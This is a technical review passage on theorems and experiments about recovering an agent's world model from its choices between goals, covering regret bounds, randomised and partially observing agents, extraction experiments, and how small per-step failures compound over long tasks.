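Cifuentes uses this type of goal to extract p, in his Theorem 4. Assume that p is at most ½. (The outsider can check this by offering one success against one failure, and swap the two outcomes if necessary.) A perfect agent prefers r successes to s failures when p^r is larger than (1−p)^s. Taking logarithms, this happens when the fraction r/s is below

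α = log(1−p) / log p

The outsider sets s = m and increases r until the agent's choice switches, which gives α to within 1/m. Since α increases steadily with p, the outsider can convert this interval into an interval for p. When p = 0.3 and m = 100, a perfect robot chooses 29 successes over 100 failures, but chooses 100 failures over 30 successes. So α is between 0.29 and 0.30, and p is between about 0.297 and 0.302.

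The conversion from α to p is less precise for rare transitions, which is why Cifuentes's O(log n/n) has a logarithm. The outsider therefore first asks the agent to choose between one success and m failures in a row. If the agent chooses the failures, p is at most about (log m)/m, and the outsider estimates it as 0. When m = 100, this happens for any p below about 0.034. Otherwise p is at least 1/(m+1), and the rest of the procedure estimates p with an error of at most 2 log(m+1)/m.

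At 100 attempts, Cifuentes's bound is 0.092, twice the 0.046 that Theorem 1 gives for a perfect agent with p = 0.3. Because of the constants, Cifuentes's bound becomes the smaller of the two only from about 900 attempts. The actual interval in the example was about 0.005 wide, so both bounds are very loose.

For an agent with some regret, the choice shows only that one chance is at least 1 − δ times the other. Taking logarithms turns this factor into a fixed term, |log(1−δ)|, while the two sides of the comparison grow with m, so the term's effect on α shrinks as 1/m. Cifuentes obtains the same O(log n/n) rate for any δ below ½, although the runs may need to be three times as long.

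Cifuentes's proof also assumes less in one respect, because the agent needs to be competent only on goals with only two branches. The number of these goals grows exponentially with depth n, whereas the number of all goals of depth n grows doubly exponentially, because any collection of sequences can be joined by "or". Richens and colleagues had used the same pair of goals in a simplified version of their algorithm, which they described as having weaker error bounds than the original. Cifuentes shows that, for large n, the simplified version's guarantee is better than their general one.

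But nobody could establish by trial that an agent is competent at these goals, which demand the most accurate models. In the example, the better option has a 0.7^100 chance of success, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶. At one complete run per second, a perfect robot would succeed about once in 100 million years. For p = ½, the chance of 100 successes in a row is about 10⁻³⁰. A robot with a regret of 0.1 and a robot with a regret of 1 would both record no successes. Someone who already knows p can calculate the regret, but has no need to extract p. By contrast, the better side of a counting bet wins at least half the time, so a couple of thousand plays are enough to estimate regret to within a few percentage points.

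### Bets on neighbouring counts

Lu and colleagues make the bet as fine as possible by asking the agent to choose between exactly r successes and exactly r + 1. The ratio of the two chances is simple:

P(X = r+1) / P(X = r) = [ (m−r) / (r+1) ] × [ p / (1−p) ]

This is 1 when r + 1 = (m+1)p, so the point at which a perfect agent switches gives p to within 1/(2(m+1)), or 0.005 at 100 attempts. For an agent with a regret of at most δ on these bets, where δ is below ½, their Theorem 3.2 gives

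|p̂ − p| ≤ 1/(2(m+1)(1−2δ)) + δp(1−p)/(1−2δ)

(The theorem calls m the maximum goal depth, but in the proof it is the number of attempts.)

The second term does not depend on m, so greater depth does not reduce it. When m is large, neighbouring counts are almost equally likely, and near the switching point each step in r changes the ratio of their probabilities by only about 1/(mp(1−p)). An agent that may be wrong by a factor of 1 − δ can therefore switch about δmp(1−p) steps too early or too late. Dividing by m leaves a constant error of about δp(1−p). For p = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the agent can switch anywhere between about 27.8% and 32.3% of the attempts, whether there are a thousand or a million.

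The robot that believes 0.31 would therefore do well on these bets at any depth. The table compares its regret on the different kinds of goal:

| Choice offered to the robot | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly r or exactly r + 1 successes, worst r | 0.03 | 0.045 | 0.046 |
| At most k or more than k, average over k | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.007 |
| At most k or more than k, worst k | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.985 |
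| All successes or all failures, worst lengths | 0.91 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |

Lu and colleagues present their bound as an improvement on Theorem 1, and at moderate depths it is. But their bound has a constant term, so the 2025 bound eventually becomes smaller. For p = 0.3, this happens at about 90 attempts if δ = 0.15, 290 if δ = 0.1, 1,500 if δ = 0.05 and 46,000 if δ = 0.01. In their own results for δ = 0.15, the 2025 bound is the closer of the two at 300 and 400 attempts.

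They also compare their result only with the general form of Theorem 1. The form for small regret, O(δ/√n) + O(1/n), has the same 1/n term, but its regret term, unlike theirs, shrinks as n grows. Its constants are worse, so for δ = 0.01 it becomes tighter than their bound only at about 1,200 attempts. Their bets are better for finding p when the agent is nearly perfect and the goals aren't very deep. These bets are also an example of deep goals on which a planner can do well with a model that never improves.

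### Is 1/n a lower limit?

Lu and colleagues argue that the 1/n in their bound is the best possible, on the strength of a second result, Theorem 3.3. Suppose an agent's regret is above γ on every goal in some set. Someone who sees only its behaviour might assume that it is competent, with a regret of at most some smaller δ, and look for a world model in which this would be true. The theorem gives a minimum for how wrong such a model must be. At least one of its transition probabilities must differ from the truth by more than

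(γ − δ)V / ((2 − δ)n)

where V is the best achievable chance of success on a goal in the set.

The result is useful as a warning, since a model that makes a bad agent look good must be wrong somewhere. But I don't think it shows that 1/n is a limit for competent agents, because it concerns agents that fail the regret bound, whereas Theorem 3.2 concerns agents that meet it. The proof also assumes that such a model exists, although the theorem being proved is that one can construct it.

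Another problem is that V may depend on n. On a counting bet, V is at least ½, so the minimum falls as 1/n. On the bets that Lu and colleagues use in Theorem 3.2, V is the chance of one exact count, which falls as 1/√n and is 0.087 for 30 successes in 100 attempts. The minimum then falls as n to the power −3/2, too fast to support a limit of 1/n. For long runs of successes or failures, V falls exponentially. With γ = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and 100 attempts, the theorem would guarantee a discrepancy of only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁹.

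The proof also treats n as a number of time steps. It relies on a lemma that a model error of Δ changes the chance of achieving a depth-n goal by at most nΔ. This is true if the agent must finish within n steps, but an "eventually" can last much longer. Suppose a button works once in a thousand presses, but never works in the model. The model error is 0.001, and the goal "eventually get the button to work" has depth 1. By the lemma, the chance of success in the model should be within 0.001 of the true chance, but the true chance is 1 and the model's is 0.

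A simpler argument also gives a limit of this kind. With m bets on neighbouring counts, the agent can switch in at most m + 1 places, so a perfect agent's answers divide the range from 0 to 1 into at most m + 1 intervals. At least one interval must be 1/(m+1) wide or more, and no estimate can guarantee an error below half that width. When δ = 0, this exactly matches the first term of Theorem 3.2. However, the argument only limits what one series of bets can reveal, and an outsider who mixes different kinds of goal may learn more.

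The final table gives the rates in terms of the number of attempts. The same rates apply to depth, with different constants. The last column gives the model error that a perfect planner can have while keeping its regret at a fixed level, for a transition that is neither very rare nor almost certain.

| Type of goal | Assumption about the agent | Guaranteed error of the extracted probability | Error a planner can afford |
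|---|---|---|---|
| At most k or more than k successes | Regret at most δ on every bet (Richens and colleagues) | 1/√m; for small δ and large m, δ/√m + 1/m | Falls as 1/√m |
| At most k or more than k successes | Average regret at most δ̄; the agent may randomise (Nayebi) | 1/√m + δ̄, on average | Constant, about δ̄ for large m |
| All successes or all failures | Regret at most δ on every choice, with δ below ½ (Cifuentes) | (log m)/m | Falls as 1/m |
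| Exactly r or exactly r + 1 successes | Regret at most δ on every bet, with δ below ½ (Lu and colleagues) | 1/m + δ | Constant, about δp(1−p) |

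## Which agents does the result cover?

Theorem 1 covers deterministic agents that see the full state of their environment and keep their regret below δ on every goal up to depth n. If even an agent that usually fails must have an accurate world model to achieve deep goals, the result could cover many AI systems, since most of them often fail at long tasks, but they would still have to meet these conditions. Relaxing the conditions one at a time shows how much the conclusion depends on each.

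### Agents that look one step ahead

Theorem 1 gives no bound for goals of depth 1, because n − 1 is then zero. Richens and colleagues show in their Theorem 2 that this is a fact about such agents rather than a weakness of the proof.

A one-step goal asks the agent to be in one of a given set of states at the next time step. The best agent takes the action with the highest chance of landing there. Suppose the outsider gives a perfect one-step robot every such goal from every position on the track and writes down its answers. Suppose also that there is a second track where both commands have the same transition probabilities, whatever those probabilities are. Neither command is ever better than the other there, so any list of answers is optimal, including the one the outsider wrote down. No method of extraction can therefore use the answers to rule out any value between 0 and 1 for any single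 transition probability.

The robot's answers rank the commands. If it presses right when asked to be at position 1, then right is at least as likely as left to get it there. A one-step agent needs only such rankings, so it doesn't have to know how reliable either command is. We learn even less from depth-one goals with "eventually", because an agent that wanders at random achieves them with probability 1.

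The construction works because a one-step goal requires the same outcome whichever command the robot chooses. It fails when the goal has one more sub-goal. Suppose the robot must either press right and then be at position 1, or press left and then be anywhere else. If both commands lead to position 1 with probability p, a perfect robot presses right when p is above ½ and left when it is below. Its answer now depends on p, so the second track no longer fits every possible list of answers.

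### Agents that toss a coin

A deterministic agent has to put everything on one side of a bet. If its δ is 0.9, it needs only a tenth of the best achievable chance of winning. But when one side wins more than about 91% of the time, the other side doesn't offer even that, so the agent must choose the likelier side. Theorem 1 therefore still works for deterministic agents that lose most of their best achievable chance.

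An agent that randomises can avoid the problem. Suppose the robot tosses a coin to choose its first command, then carries out whichever side it picked. It wins each bet with probability ½, and no agent can win with probability above 1, so its regret is at most ½. This holds at any depth, even if the robot knows nothing about p.

Cifuentes proved a version of the theorem for randomised agents, his Theorem 2, which accordingly requires δ to be below ½. Let F be the chance that the better side of a bet wins. If the agent picks the worse side with probability w, its chance of success falls by w(2F − 1). The regret guarantee allows it to fall by at most δF. It follows that the agent must pick the better side more than half the time whenever

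F > 1 / (2(1−δ))

For δ = 0.1 this threshold is 56%, and for δ = 0.4 it is 83%. The outsider finds the highest k at which the agent is at least as likely to choose "more than k" as "at most k", and divides it by m. The error of this estimate satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1−p)L / m ) + 2L/(3m) + 1/m, where L = log( 2(1−δ) / (1−2δ) )

The logarithm makes the bound grow slowly at first as δ increases, but there is no bound at δ = ½. With p = 0.3 and 1,000 attempts, the bound is 0.020 for δ = 0.1 and 0.044 for δ = 0.49, compared with 0.015 and 0.020 for a deterministic agent.

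The proof assumes the agent's choice probabilities are known. Someone who sees only one answer at a time has to repeat each question to estimate them, and the agent's preference may be very slight. With δ = 0.49, an agent may choose a side only 51% of the time even when that side is certain to win. It would take nearly 7,000 repetitions of a single question to be 95% sure which side such an agent favours.

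The limit of ½ holds for every kind of goal, though Cifuentes attributes it to the use of two-sided bets. Suppose the robot's designers gave it two models, one in which the right command works 10% of the time and one in which it works 90% of the time. For each goal, the robot tosses a coin to select a model and then acts perfectly according to that model. If one of the two models is true, the robot selects it half the time, so its regret is at most ½ on every goal of every depth. Since the robot behaves the same way whichever model is true, the outsider can't work out whether p is 0.1 or 0.9, whatever questions they ask. With ten models, the same method keeps regret at or below 0.9.

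The claim that even a high failure rate requires an accurate model is therefore false for randomised agents. A deterministic robot might try to get the same effect by using the environment as a source of randomness, for example by issuing a command a few times and seeing where it ends up. The bets prevent this because the robot's first command has to be its answer.

### Agents that are good on average

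People can measure a system's average regret across goals, but they can rarely guarantee its regret on the worst one. Nayebi's bound for an average regret of δ̄ also covers agents that randomise. The bound is t/√m + δ̄/c plus a term of order 1/m.

The bound rests on the cost of a single bad bet. Suppose the better side wins with probability ½ + g, and the agent picks the other side with probability w. The agent's regret on that bet is then at least

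w × 4g / (1 + 2g)

Always picking the wrong side costs 0.08 on a 52–48 bet and 0.89 on a 90–10 bet.

The constants t and c come from the margin γ that separates near-even bets from lopsided ones. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most about 2t√(mp(1−p)) thresholds have a margin below γ, where t = √((1+2γ)/(1−2γ)). On the others, each wrong choice has regret of at least c = 4γ/(1+2γ). As m grows, the analyst can raise γ towards ½, which brings c close to 1. The guarantee then approaches δ̄ but never falls below it.

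The table compares the guarantees for p = 0.3. The figures for average regret use the best value of γ and leave out the 1/m term.

| Agent | Attempts | Error bound at regret 0.1 | At regret 0.4 | At regret 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, regret bounded on every bet (Richens and colleagues) | 1,000 | 0.015 | 0.019 | 0.046 |
| | 1,000,000 | 0.0005 | 0.0006 | 0.0014 |
| Randomised, regret bounded on every bet (Cifuentes) | 1,000 | 0.020 | 0.030 | none |
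| | 1,000,000 | 0.0006 | 0.0009 | none |
| Regret bounded on average (Nayebi) | 1,000 | 0.19 | 0.54 | above 0.9 |
| | 1,000,000 | 0.11 | 0.41 | above 0.9 |

Guessing ½ for every probability would be off by only 0.2 here. An average regret of 0.4 therefore gives no useful guarantee at any depth, and greater depth no longer compensates for frequent failure.

An agent can also achieve a low average regret with little skill. Consider an agent that answers "at most k" to every bet and then wanders at random until it has made its attempts. On a deep bet about a transition with probability p, it is wrong for a share p of the thresholds. For any state and action, the probabilities of all next states add up to 1, so their average is 1 divided by the number of states. In an environment with 1,000 states, the agent's average regret is therefore only about 0.001. The model extracted from its answers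 also has an average error of about 0.001, even though it gives every transition a probability of zero.

This is consistent with the theorem, since both averages are within its bound. But in a large environment nearly all transitions are impossible or rare, so an average over all of them mostly tests whether the agent knows that. A test that concentrated on the transitions that do happen would be more informative.

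### Agents that are uneven

Lu and colleagues argue that expecting the same δ on every goal is unrealistic. Their Proposition 3.1 concerns deterministic Markovian policies, in which the agent's action depends only on the goal and the current state. If such a policy is suboptimal on some goal, then for every δ below 1 there is a goal depth at which it violates the regret bound.

Their proof repeats a goal on which the agent falls short. When asked to visit either end of the original track and return at once to the centre, the robot goes left, which gives it 90% of the best achievable chance of success. If the goal is to do this 22 times in a row and the robot goes left every time, its chance is 0.9²², or 9.8%, of the best achievable, so its regret is above 0.9. With 44 repetitions, its regret is above 0.99. These goals have depths of only 44 and 88.

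The proof assumes that the robot acts on each repetition as it does when asked only once. But a goal-conditioned agent receives the whole goal as its input, so it could act differently. For example, a robot could go left when asked for a single visit and pursue every other goal optimally. This robot isn't optimal, but its regret is at most 0.1 at every depth. It must remember its progress, so it isn't Markovian and the proposition doesn't apply to it.

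There is a much shorter proof for agents with no memory at all. Suppose the robot's goal is to press right at the centre and later press left there. A deterministic robot that looks only at its present position chooses the same command every time it is at the centre, so it is certain to fail at a goal the best agent is certain to achieve. Every such agent therefore has a regret of 1 at depth 2 and does not satisfy the premise of Theorem 1 at any depth above 1.

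The argument from repetition still reasonably describes agents that carry their habits from one task to the next. The claim that greater depth makes up for a high δ assumes that δ stays fixed as n grows, but δ isn't constant for these agents. For the robot that keeps going left, it rises with n. The denominator of the error bound contains m(1−δ), and this robot's 1−δ falls by at least a tenth of its value with each extra attempt. The product therefore peaks at nine or ten attempts and then shrinks towards zero. For p = 0.3, the robot's error bound never falls below about 0.25, and it rises with depth beyond ten attempts.

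However, the robot may still answer the outsider's bets well. Richens and colleagues point out that their proof uses only a small set of goals, and one can bound the error for a given transition from the agent's regret on the bets about that transition. Uneven performance is therefore a bigger problem for the premise as stated than for extracting the world model.

Lu and colleagues build on this by certifying transitions one at a time. From the agent's answers, their algorithm computes the range in which the transition probability must lie if the agent's regret is at most δ, and certifies the transition if the true probability is in that range. The outsider needs the true probability, or a good estimate from a simulator or logs, before starting, so the method is a way to audit what the agent knows rather than to learn about the environment. It also checks only the agent's first actions, so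 an agent that chose the right side of every bet but then failed in the attempts would pass.

### Agents that can't see everything

Richens and colleagues left open what happens when the agent can't see the full state of its environment. For example, a camera may not show what is behind a door, so several states may look the same. As Nayebi explains, the agent's choice then reflects a mixture of the states that fit what it has seen, so the choice no longer isolates one transition probability.

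Cifuentes's Theorem 3 nonetheless extends his result for randomised agents to this case, with the same bound. Suppose the robot on the track is blindfolded and presses its two commands at random. Sometimes it presses right while at the centre, and each such press works with probability p. If it continues long enough to make m of these presses, the number of successes follows the same binomial distribution as for a robot that can see. No agent can do better once it has chosen its side, so the only decision that matters is the first command. To choose that command correctly, the robot has to know p.

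The result recovers the true transition probabilities even in an environment where every state looks the same. But its premise is odd, because the goals refer to the true states, which the blindfolded robot can't see. The robot can achieve a goal without ever finding out, so somebody who can see the track has to keep score. The robot also can't learn p from its own presses, so it would have to get the information from elsewhere, such as reports of its scores.

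Cifuentes discusses stating goals in terms of what the agent observes instead. If all states look the same, every agent is optimal for such goals, even one that knows nothing, and an outsider can't recover any transition probabilities. He leaves open which transitions an outsider could recover in less extreme cases.

Nayebi takes this second route and aims to recover the agent's ability to predict observations rather than the hidden states. A test consists of a fixed sequence of actions and a set of observation sequences that count as success. Given everything the agent has observed so far, each test has some probability of success, and the list of these probabilities is called the predictive state. The agent bets on whether the test will succeed, and then the same sequence of actions runs whichever way it bet.

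In Nayebi's Theorem 2, low average regret on these bets means the agent rarely bets on the less likely outcome of a test when the other outcome is much more likely. The theorem is informative only if the evaluation includes a substantial share of tests that will probably succeed and of tests that will probably fail. Otherwise an agent could do well by always giving the same answer, like the one above that always said "at most k".

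Such bets don't reveal the probabilities, even when the agent makes them perfectly. Nayebi proves this in Proposition 1 with an environment that works like a covered coin. The coin shows heads with probability r > ½, and once uncovered it shows the same face forever. The best policy is to bet on any test that counts an endless run of heads as a success, and against all the others. This policy is the same for r = 0.6 and r = 0.9, so an observer can't tell from the agent's bets which value is correct.

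The remedy is to offer a choice between the test and a lottery with a known chance of winning, and to vary that chance. With K evenly spaced lotteries, the outsider estimates the test's probability as the share of lotteries that the agent turns down in favour of the test. In Theorem 3, Nayebi bounds the average squared error of this estimate by

2δ̄ + 1/(4K²)

With a perfect agent and 100 lotteries, the typical error is at most 0.005. With an average regret of 0.01, the bound rises to 0.14, and more lotteries won't reduce it much. The bound is this loose because a small error in p adds very little regret. An agent that puts p at 0.31 when it is 0.30 chooses wrongly only when the lottery's chance is between those two values, and there the two options are almost equally good. Its average regret is less than 0.0002, compared with about 0.01 on very deep counting bets.

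This result does not depend on goal depth. A test can be a single press, because the lottery supplies the known odds that one-step goals lacked. In Theorem 1, the outsider has no lottery and must build a scale from many repetitions of the same transition, so the goals must be deep. But the lottery also makes this result less surprising. An agent that chooses well between a test and a series of lotteries is more or less stating its probability for the test, so the premise is close to the conclusion.

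A list of test probabilities describes what the agent expects after one history of observations. To simulate the environment, the outsider also needs a rule for updating the list after each new action and observation. By Nayebi's Theorem 4, the outsider can recover this rule if the update is linear and a finite set of core tests can describe the predictive state. The outsider must question the agent after several histories, and the agent's regret must be very low. For five core tests, two actions and five possible observations, the guarantee requires an average regret below about 0.0005, even in the convenient case where each test is certain to succeed after one history and certain to fail after the other four.

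Theorem 5 concerns memory. Suppose two histories end with the same observation, but a test will probably succeed after one and probably fail after the other. An agent whose memory doesn't distinguish them must give the same answer to both, so it will be wrong about one. If "probably" means at least 75%, its average regret is at least a third of the share of cases in which this happens. The theorem therefore implies that a competent agent must remember the parts of the past that affect the test results, but not that it must remember anything else.

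Some information about an environment cannot be recovered even if the agent is perfect and sees the full state. In Corollary 2, Nayebi compares two environments with two actions and a hidden fair coin. In one, the coin alone determines the next state, while in the other, one of the actions reverses the coin's effect. Each action leads to each next state half the time in both environments, so their transition probabilities are identical. But they differ in what would have happened if the agent had acted differently on a particular occasion, and no bet on actual outcomes can reveal which environment the agent is in.

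Any method of this kind has the practical difficulty of returning to a chosen history. In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav assume that the outsider can restart the environment until the wanted history comes up again, and then ask the next question. (A POMDP is a Markov decision process in which the agent sees only part of the state.) They show that an agent that is optimal on a rich enough class of goals must encode a model of how its observations evolve.

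If each observation had an even chance of matching, an exact history of 20 observations would come up about once in a million restarts. To avoid such long waits, Goyal and Yadav also accept histories that leave the agent with roughly the right beliefs about the hidden state. This reduces the number of samples exponentially and adds only a small, bounded error. Their result is for optimal agents, whereas Nayebi's theorems allow some regret. The recovered model predicts what the agent will see, so the outsider cannot distinguish two hidden mechanisms that always produce the same observations, however often they restart the environment.

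## What have extraction experiments found?

Two groups have tried to extract a world model from an agent's choices alone. Both used simulated environments whose true transition probabilities they knew, so they could measure the extracted model's error directly.

Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each action had at most five possible outcomes in any state, so reaching a chosen state took some navigation. They trained each agent on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random actions, with ten agents for each amount. Each agent used this experience to estimate a table of transition probabilities, then planned optimally as if the table were correct.

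These agents are model-based by construction. The extraction algorithm uses only their choices, but the experimenters already know that those choices are based on a table. The experiment can therefore show how well extraction recovers such a table, but not whether an agent trained without one would carry the same information.

### The simplified algorithm

The experiment uses Algorithm 2, which relies on the choice between runs of successes and runs of failures that Cifuentes later analysed. The algorithm fixes the run of the more likely outcome at length N and lengthens the other run until the agent switches. It then subtracts ½ from the length at which the agent switched and solves for the probability that would make the two runs equally likely.

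For example, if p = 0.2 and N = 100, a perfect agent prefers 13 successes to 100 failures, but prefers 100 failures to 14 successes. The algorithm solves p^13.5 = (1−p)^100 and estimates p as 0.197.

Richens and colleagues ran this for every transition at query depths from 10 to 600. The table gives the mean error of the recovered probabilities for four of their eleven amounts of experience:

| Query depth | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 5,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
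|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.082 | 0.066 |
| 20 | 0.160 | 0.088 | 0.059 | 0.044 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.046 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.044 | 0.031 |

Deeper queries help at first because they make the possible estimates more closely spaced. With runs of 10, the algorithm returns the same estimate, about 0.11, for every probability below about 0.165. With runs of 600, only probabilities below about 0.008 share the lowest estimate. But the improvement nearly stops between depths of 50 and 100, and for the least experienced agents there was little improvement even before that.

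The remaining error is the agent's own. There are 100 combinations of state and action, so 10,000 random steps give about 100 visits to each. If an outcome has a probability of 0.2, its observed frequency in 100 visits will be off by about 0.032 on average. The extracted models were off by 0.031. For 2,000 steps the same calculation gives 0.070, and the extracted models were off by 0.072. (The match assumes that the reported averages leave out impossible transitions, which the agent never saw and correctly put at zero. Including them would bring the expected error at 10,000 steps down to about 0.008.)

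### Query depth and competence depth

The table's rows show only query depth, the depth of the goals that the experimenter asks about. The claim that deeper goals require better models concerns competence depth, the depth to which the agent keeps its regret low, so the table does not test it. Theorem 1 uses n for both depths because it assumes that the agent meets its guarantee on every goal in the test. In the experiment, the two depths differ. An agent with 500 steps of experience will answer a question of depth 600, but it answers from its own table, which is off by about 0.155, and asking deeper questions cannot correct that error.

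Richens and colleagues separately measured competence depth, the greatest depth n at which an agent's average regret stayed at or below 0.04. As n increased, the mean error of the extracted model fell roughly as 1/√n, like the bound in Theorem 1.

I would be cautious about treating this as confirmation of the theorem. The experiment compares agents with different amounts of experience, and more experience improves both the table and the competence depth. The theorem's premise also failed. For every amount of experience and every depth, the agents had a regret of 1 on some goals, and Theorem 1 guarantees nothing at that level of regret. The theory for average regret doesn't predict the trend either, since its bound has a term that stays constant as depth increases.

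When goals are made of long runs, even a well-trained agent can easily have a worst-case regret of 1. Suppose an outcome has a probability of 0.2 and the agent's table lists it as 0.23, an ordinary error for the best-trained agents. Given a choice between 17 successes in a row and 100 failures in a row, the agent picks the successes, and its regret is above 0.99.

Extraction still worked because the agents acted consistently with their own tables. Richens and colleagues point out that Theorem 1 also holds if regret is measured inside the agent's own model, in which case the algorithm returns that model instead of the true one. By this measure the experimental agents had no regret, since they planned perfectly with their tables. Algorithm 2 therefore had to return each table to within the algorithm's resolution, whether or not the table was accurate.

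An agent that plans badly would be a harder test, because it could have an accurate table and still choose the wrong run. The algorithm would then underestimate the table's accuracy. Richens and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and note that methods that examine the agent's internals might work.

### Certifying transitions one at a time

Lu and colleagues used an environment of the same size and a similar kind of agent. They trained ten agents on 4,000 random steps each. Where an agent had never tried an action, its table gave every next state the same probability. They drew 100 transitions at random from those with probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95, ran their certification procedure on them, and averaged the error over those that passed.

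At 100 attempts and δ = 0.01, Lu and colleagues' bound for the certified transitions was 0.67%. They contrast this with 5.31% for the 2025 theorem, but that figure is the gap between the older bound and the measured error. The corresponding gap for their own bound is 0.35 percentage points, about a tenth of the older gap after correcting the older gap for the mix-up between attempts and depth.

However, only 7.3% of the transitions passed at this setting, and their low error follows from how the procedure selects them. A transition passes only if its true probability lies in the same narrow range as the estimate, so those that pass would have low error for any agent, however little it knew.

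The pass rate is also about what luck would produce. After 4,000 steps, an agent has tried each action in each state about 40 times, so its estimate of a probability of 0.2 has a standard error of 0.063. The range for δ = 0.01 extends about 0.0066 either side of the true value, and an estimate with that standard error falls within it about 8% of the time. For δ = 0.1, the range extends about 0.022 either side, which predicts a pass rate of 27%, and the actual rate was 29.2%. So the agent probably estimated most of the certified transitions well by chance, since it had no more experience of them than of the others.

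Fewer transitions pass as the number of attempts increases, because more attempts narrow the range while the agent's table stays the same. At 400 attempts and δ = 0.01, only 3.2% passed. Among uncertified transitions, the error stayed high at every depth, the same plateau as in the 2025 experiment.

Lu and colleagues then tried a maze with 625 states. The agent built its table from 30,000 random steps, about ten for each state-action pair, and planned the shortest path according to the table. They placed a key and a door at certified transitions, and a pen and paper at transitions that failed certification. The agent reached the key and the door by nearly optimal routes. On the way to the pen and paper, it ran into walls and often got stuck in loops.

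This experiment illustrates reasonably well why local accuracy matters, since a planner can do well with an inaccurate model if its path avoids the inaccurate parts. It is weaker evidence for certification, because the experimenters chose where to put the objects after seeing which transitions passed, and they show typical paths without giving success rates. Certification here also relied on the true transition probabilities.

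Lu and colleagues report a puzzling result from an additional test in an Atari-based environment with 100 states. The mean error at δ = 0.01 rises from 0.028 at 10 attempts to 0.053 at 100. Their theorem limits the error on a certified transition to at most 0.0076 at 100 attempts, so these can't be errors on certified transitions in the theorem's sense. They still count the results as support for their main claims.

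### Model-free agents

The more interesting experiment would recover a transition table from the choices of an agent that was never given one. No one seems to have published such an experiment yet, for either model-free agents or language models.

The closest work is *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026), which studies model-free agents that learn Q-values. A Q-value estimates the total future reward from taking a given action in a given state, with later rewards discounted (counted for less). Q-values should satisfy the Bellman equation, under which the value of an action equals the reward it brings next plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. Ordinary training adjusts the Q-values until they satisfy this equation on observed transitions. The paper's method, P-learning, instead keeps the Q-values fixed and adjusts a model of the transitions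 until the equation holds.

One goal is often too few to extract a world model. In a maze with a single exit, the value of a move shows how far the next cell is from the exit, so two cells at the same distance look alike. Values for other goals can distinguish them. If outcomes are random, the general guarantee requires at least as many goals as there are states, although fewer are enough when each action can lead to only a few states.

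In practice, a few goals were enough to extract an accurate model. Letcher and colleagues trained agents to control Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, on only four target positions for the fingertip. The Q-values were inaccurate, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the extracted model had an error of only 0.00012. A likely reason is that training makes each Q-value agree with the value of the state that came next, and this relation can hold even when both values are wrong. Letcher and colleagues then trained new policies entirely inside the extracted model. These policies were close to optimal on three unfamiliar goals, including reaching a given joint velocity, although the original agents had been rewarded only for position.

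They also varied the size of the agents' networks and found a rank correlation of −0.98 between an agent's reward and the error of its extracted model. This fits the idea that more capable agents have better world models, and nobody built a model into these agents. But the experiment varied network size, not goal depth, so it doesn't show how accuracy changes with longer sequences of sub-goals.

In MountainCar, an underpowered car must rock its way up a hill. Models extracted from two agents, one trained on positions and the other on velocities, were about 42 times closer to each other than to the truth. Letcher and colleagues take this as a sign that agents with different objectives can learn the same model. However, the two models also share most of their error, and some of that error may come from the extraction method.

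P-learning needs the agent's Q-values and the reward functions as well as the agent's policy, so it isn't extraction in the sense of Theorem 1. It doesn't apply to agents that don't learn Q-values. Letcher and colleagues haven't extended it to partially observable environments or tested it in very large finite ones.

### Language models

*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) proves that an agent able to carry out a suitable set of instructions must have a partial world model that covers the actions relevant to those instructions. In the paper's experiments with simulated tabletop robots, a language model predicts what each action will do, and a planner searches through the predictions. Restricting the search to relevant actions led to higher rewards than using a full model. But the experiments get these predictions by asking the language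 model directly, so they don't test whether its choices between goals reveal the same information.

Recovering a world model from those choices would be harder than in the simulations, because a language model usually samples its answers and can reply differently to the same question. The algorithm in the earlier theorem about changed environments assumes unlimited exact queries. Levine lists as an open problem how many sampled answers one would need to recover a causal model under that theorem.

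A language model's actions may also fail to reflect its beliefs. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) analyses 3,194 decisions from 200 runs of the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b in a grid world. The study infers the model's beliefs about its current state and its preferences between states, but not transition probabilities. Even after the model had reasoned about its move, the inferred preferences predicted only 45.2% of its actions on held-out data. In three of the failures described, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then moved that way. Someone inferring its beliefs from its actions alone could have wrongly concluded that the direction was open.

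## How fast do small failures add up over a long task?

An agent can make mistakes even when its world model is right. For example, a language model may correctly report that a direction is blocked and then move that way anyway. Agents also mistype file names, drop objects and lose their place in a plan. Over a long task, rare slips like these can do more harm than an inaccurate transition probability, because a single one may ruin all the work before it.

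### The basic law

Suppose that each step of a task has a chance η of failing, given that all the earlier steps succeeded, and that a failed step ends the task. If η is the same throughout, the agent completes the first step with probability 1 − η, the first two with probability (1 − η)², and all n steps with probability

(1 − η)ⁿ

| Steps (n) | η = 1% | η = 0.1% | η = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
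| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |
| 10,000 | effectively 0 | 0.005% | 37% |
| Length at which success falls to one half | 69 | 693 | 6,931 |

For small η, success falls to one half at about 0.69/η steps, so an agent that fails a tenth as often can take ten times as many steps before its chance of success drops to that level. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this relation in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that single-step tests understate progress. A rise in step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks minor on such a test, but it increases the number of steps an agent can complete with a 50% chance of success from 69 to 693. If the agent has to succeed 99% of the time, it can manage only ten steps even with η at 0.1%.

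### What changes the curve

The law assumes that every task is equally risky. Suppose instead that η is 0.1% on half of the tasks and 1.9% on the other half, so it still averages 1%. Success over 100 steps is then 53% rather than 37%, and over 1,000 steps it is 18% rather than 0.004%. After 300 steps, more than 99% of the surviving runs are on the easier tasks. In the pooled results, the failure rate would therefore fall from 1% towards 0.1% as tasks got longer, although it is constant within every task.

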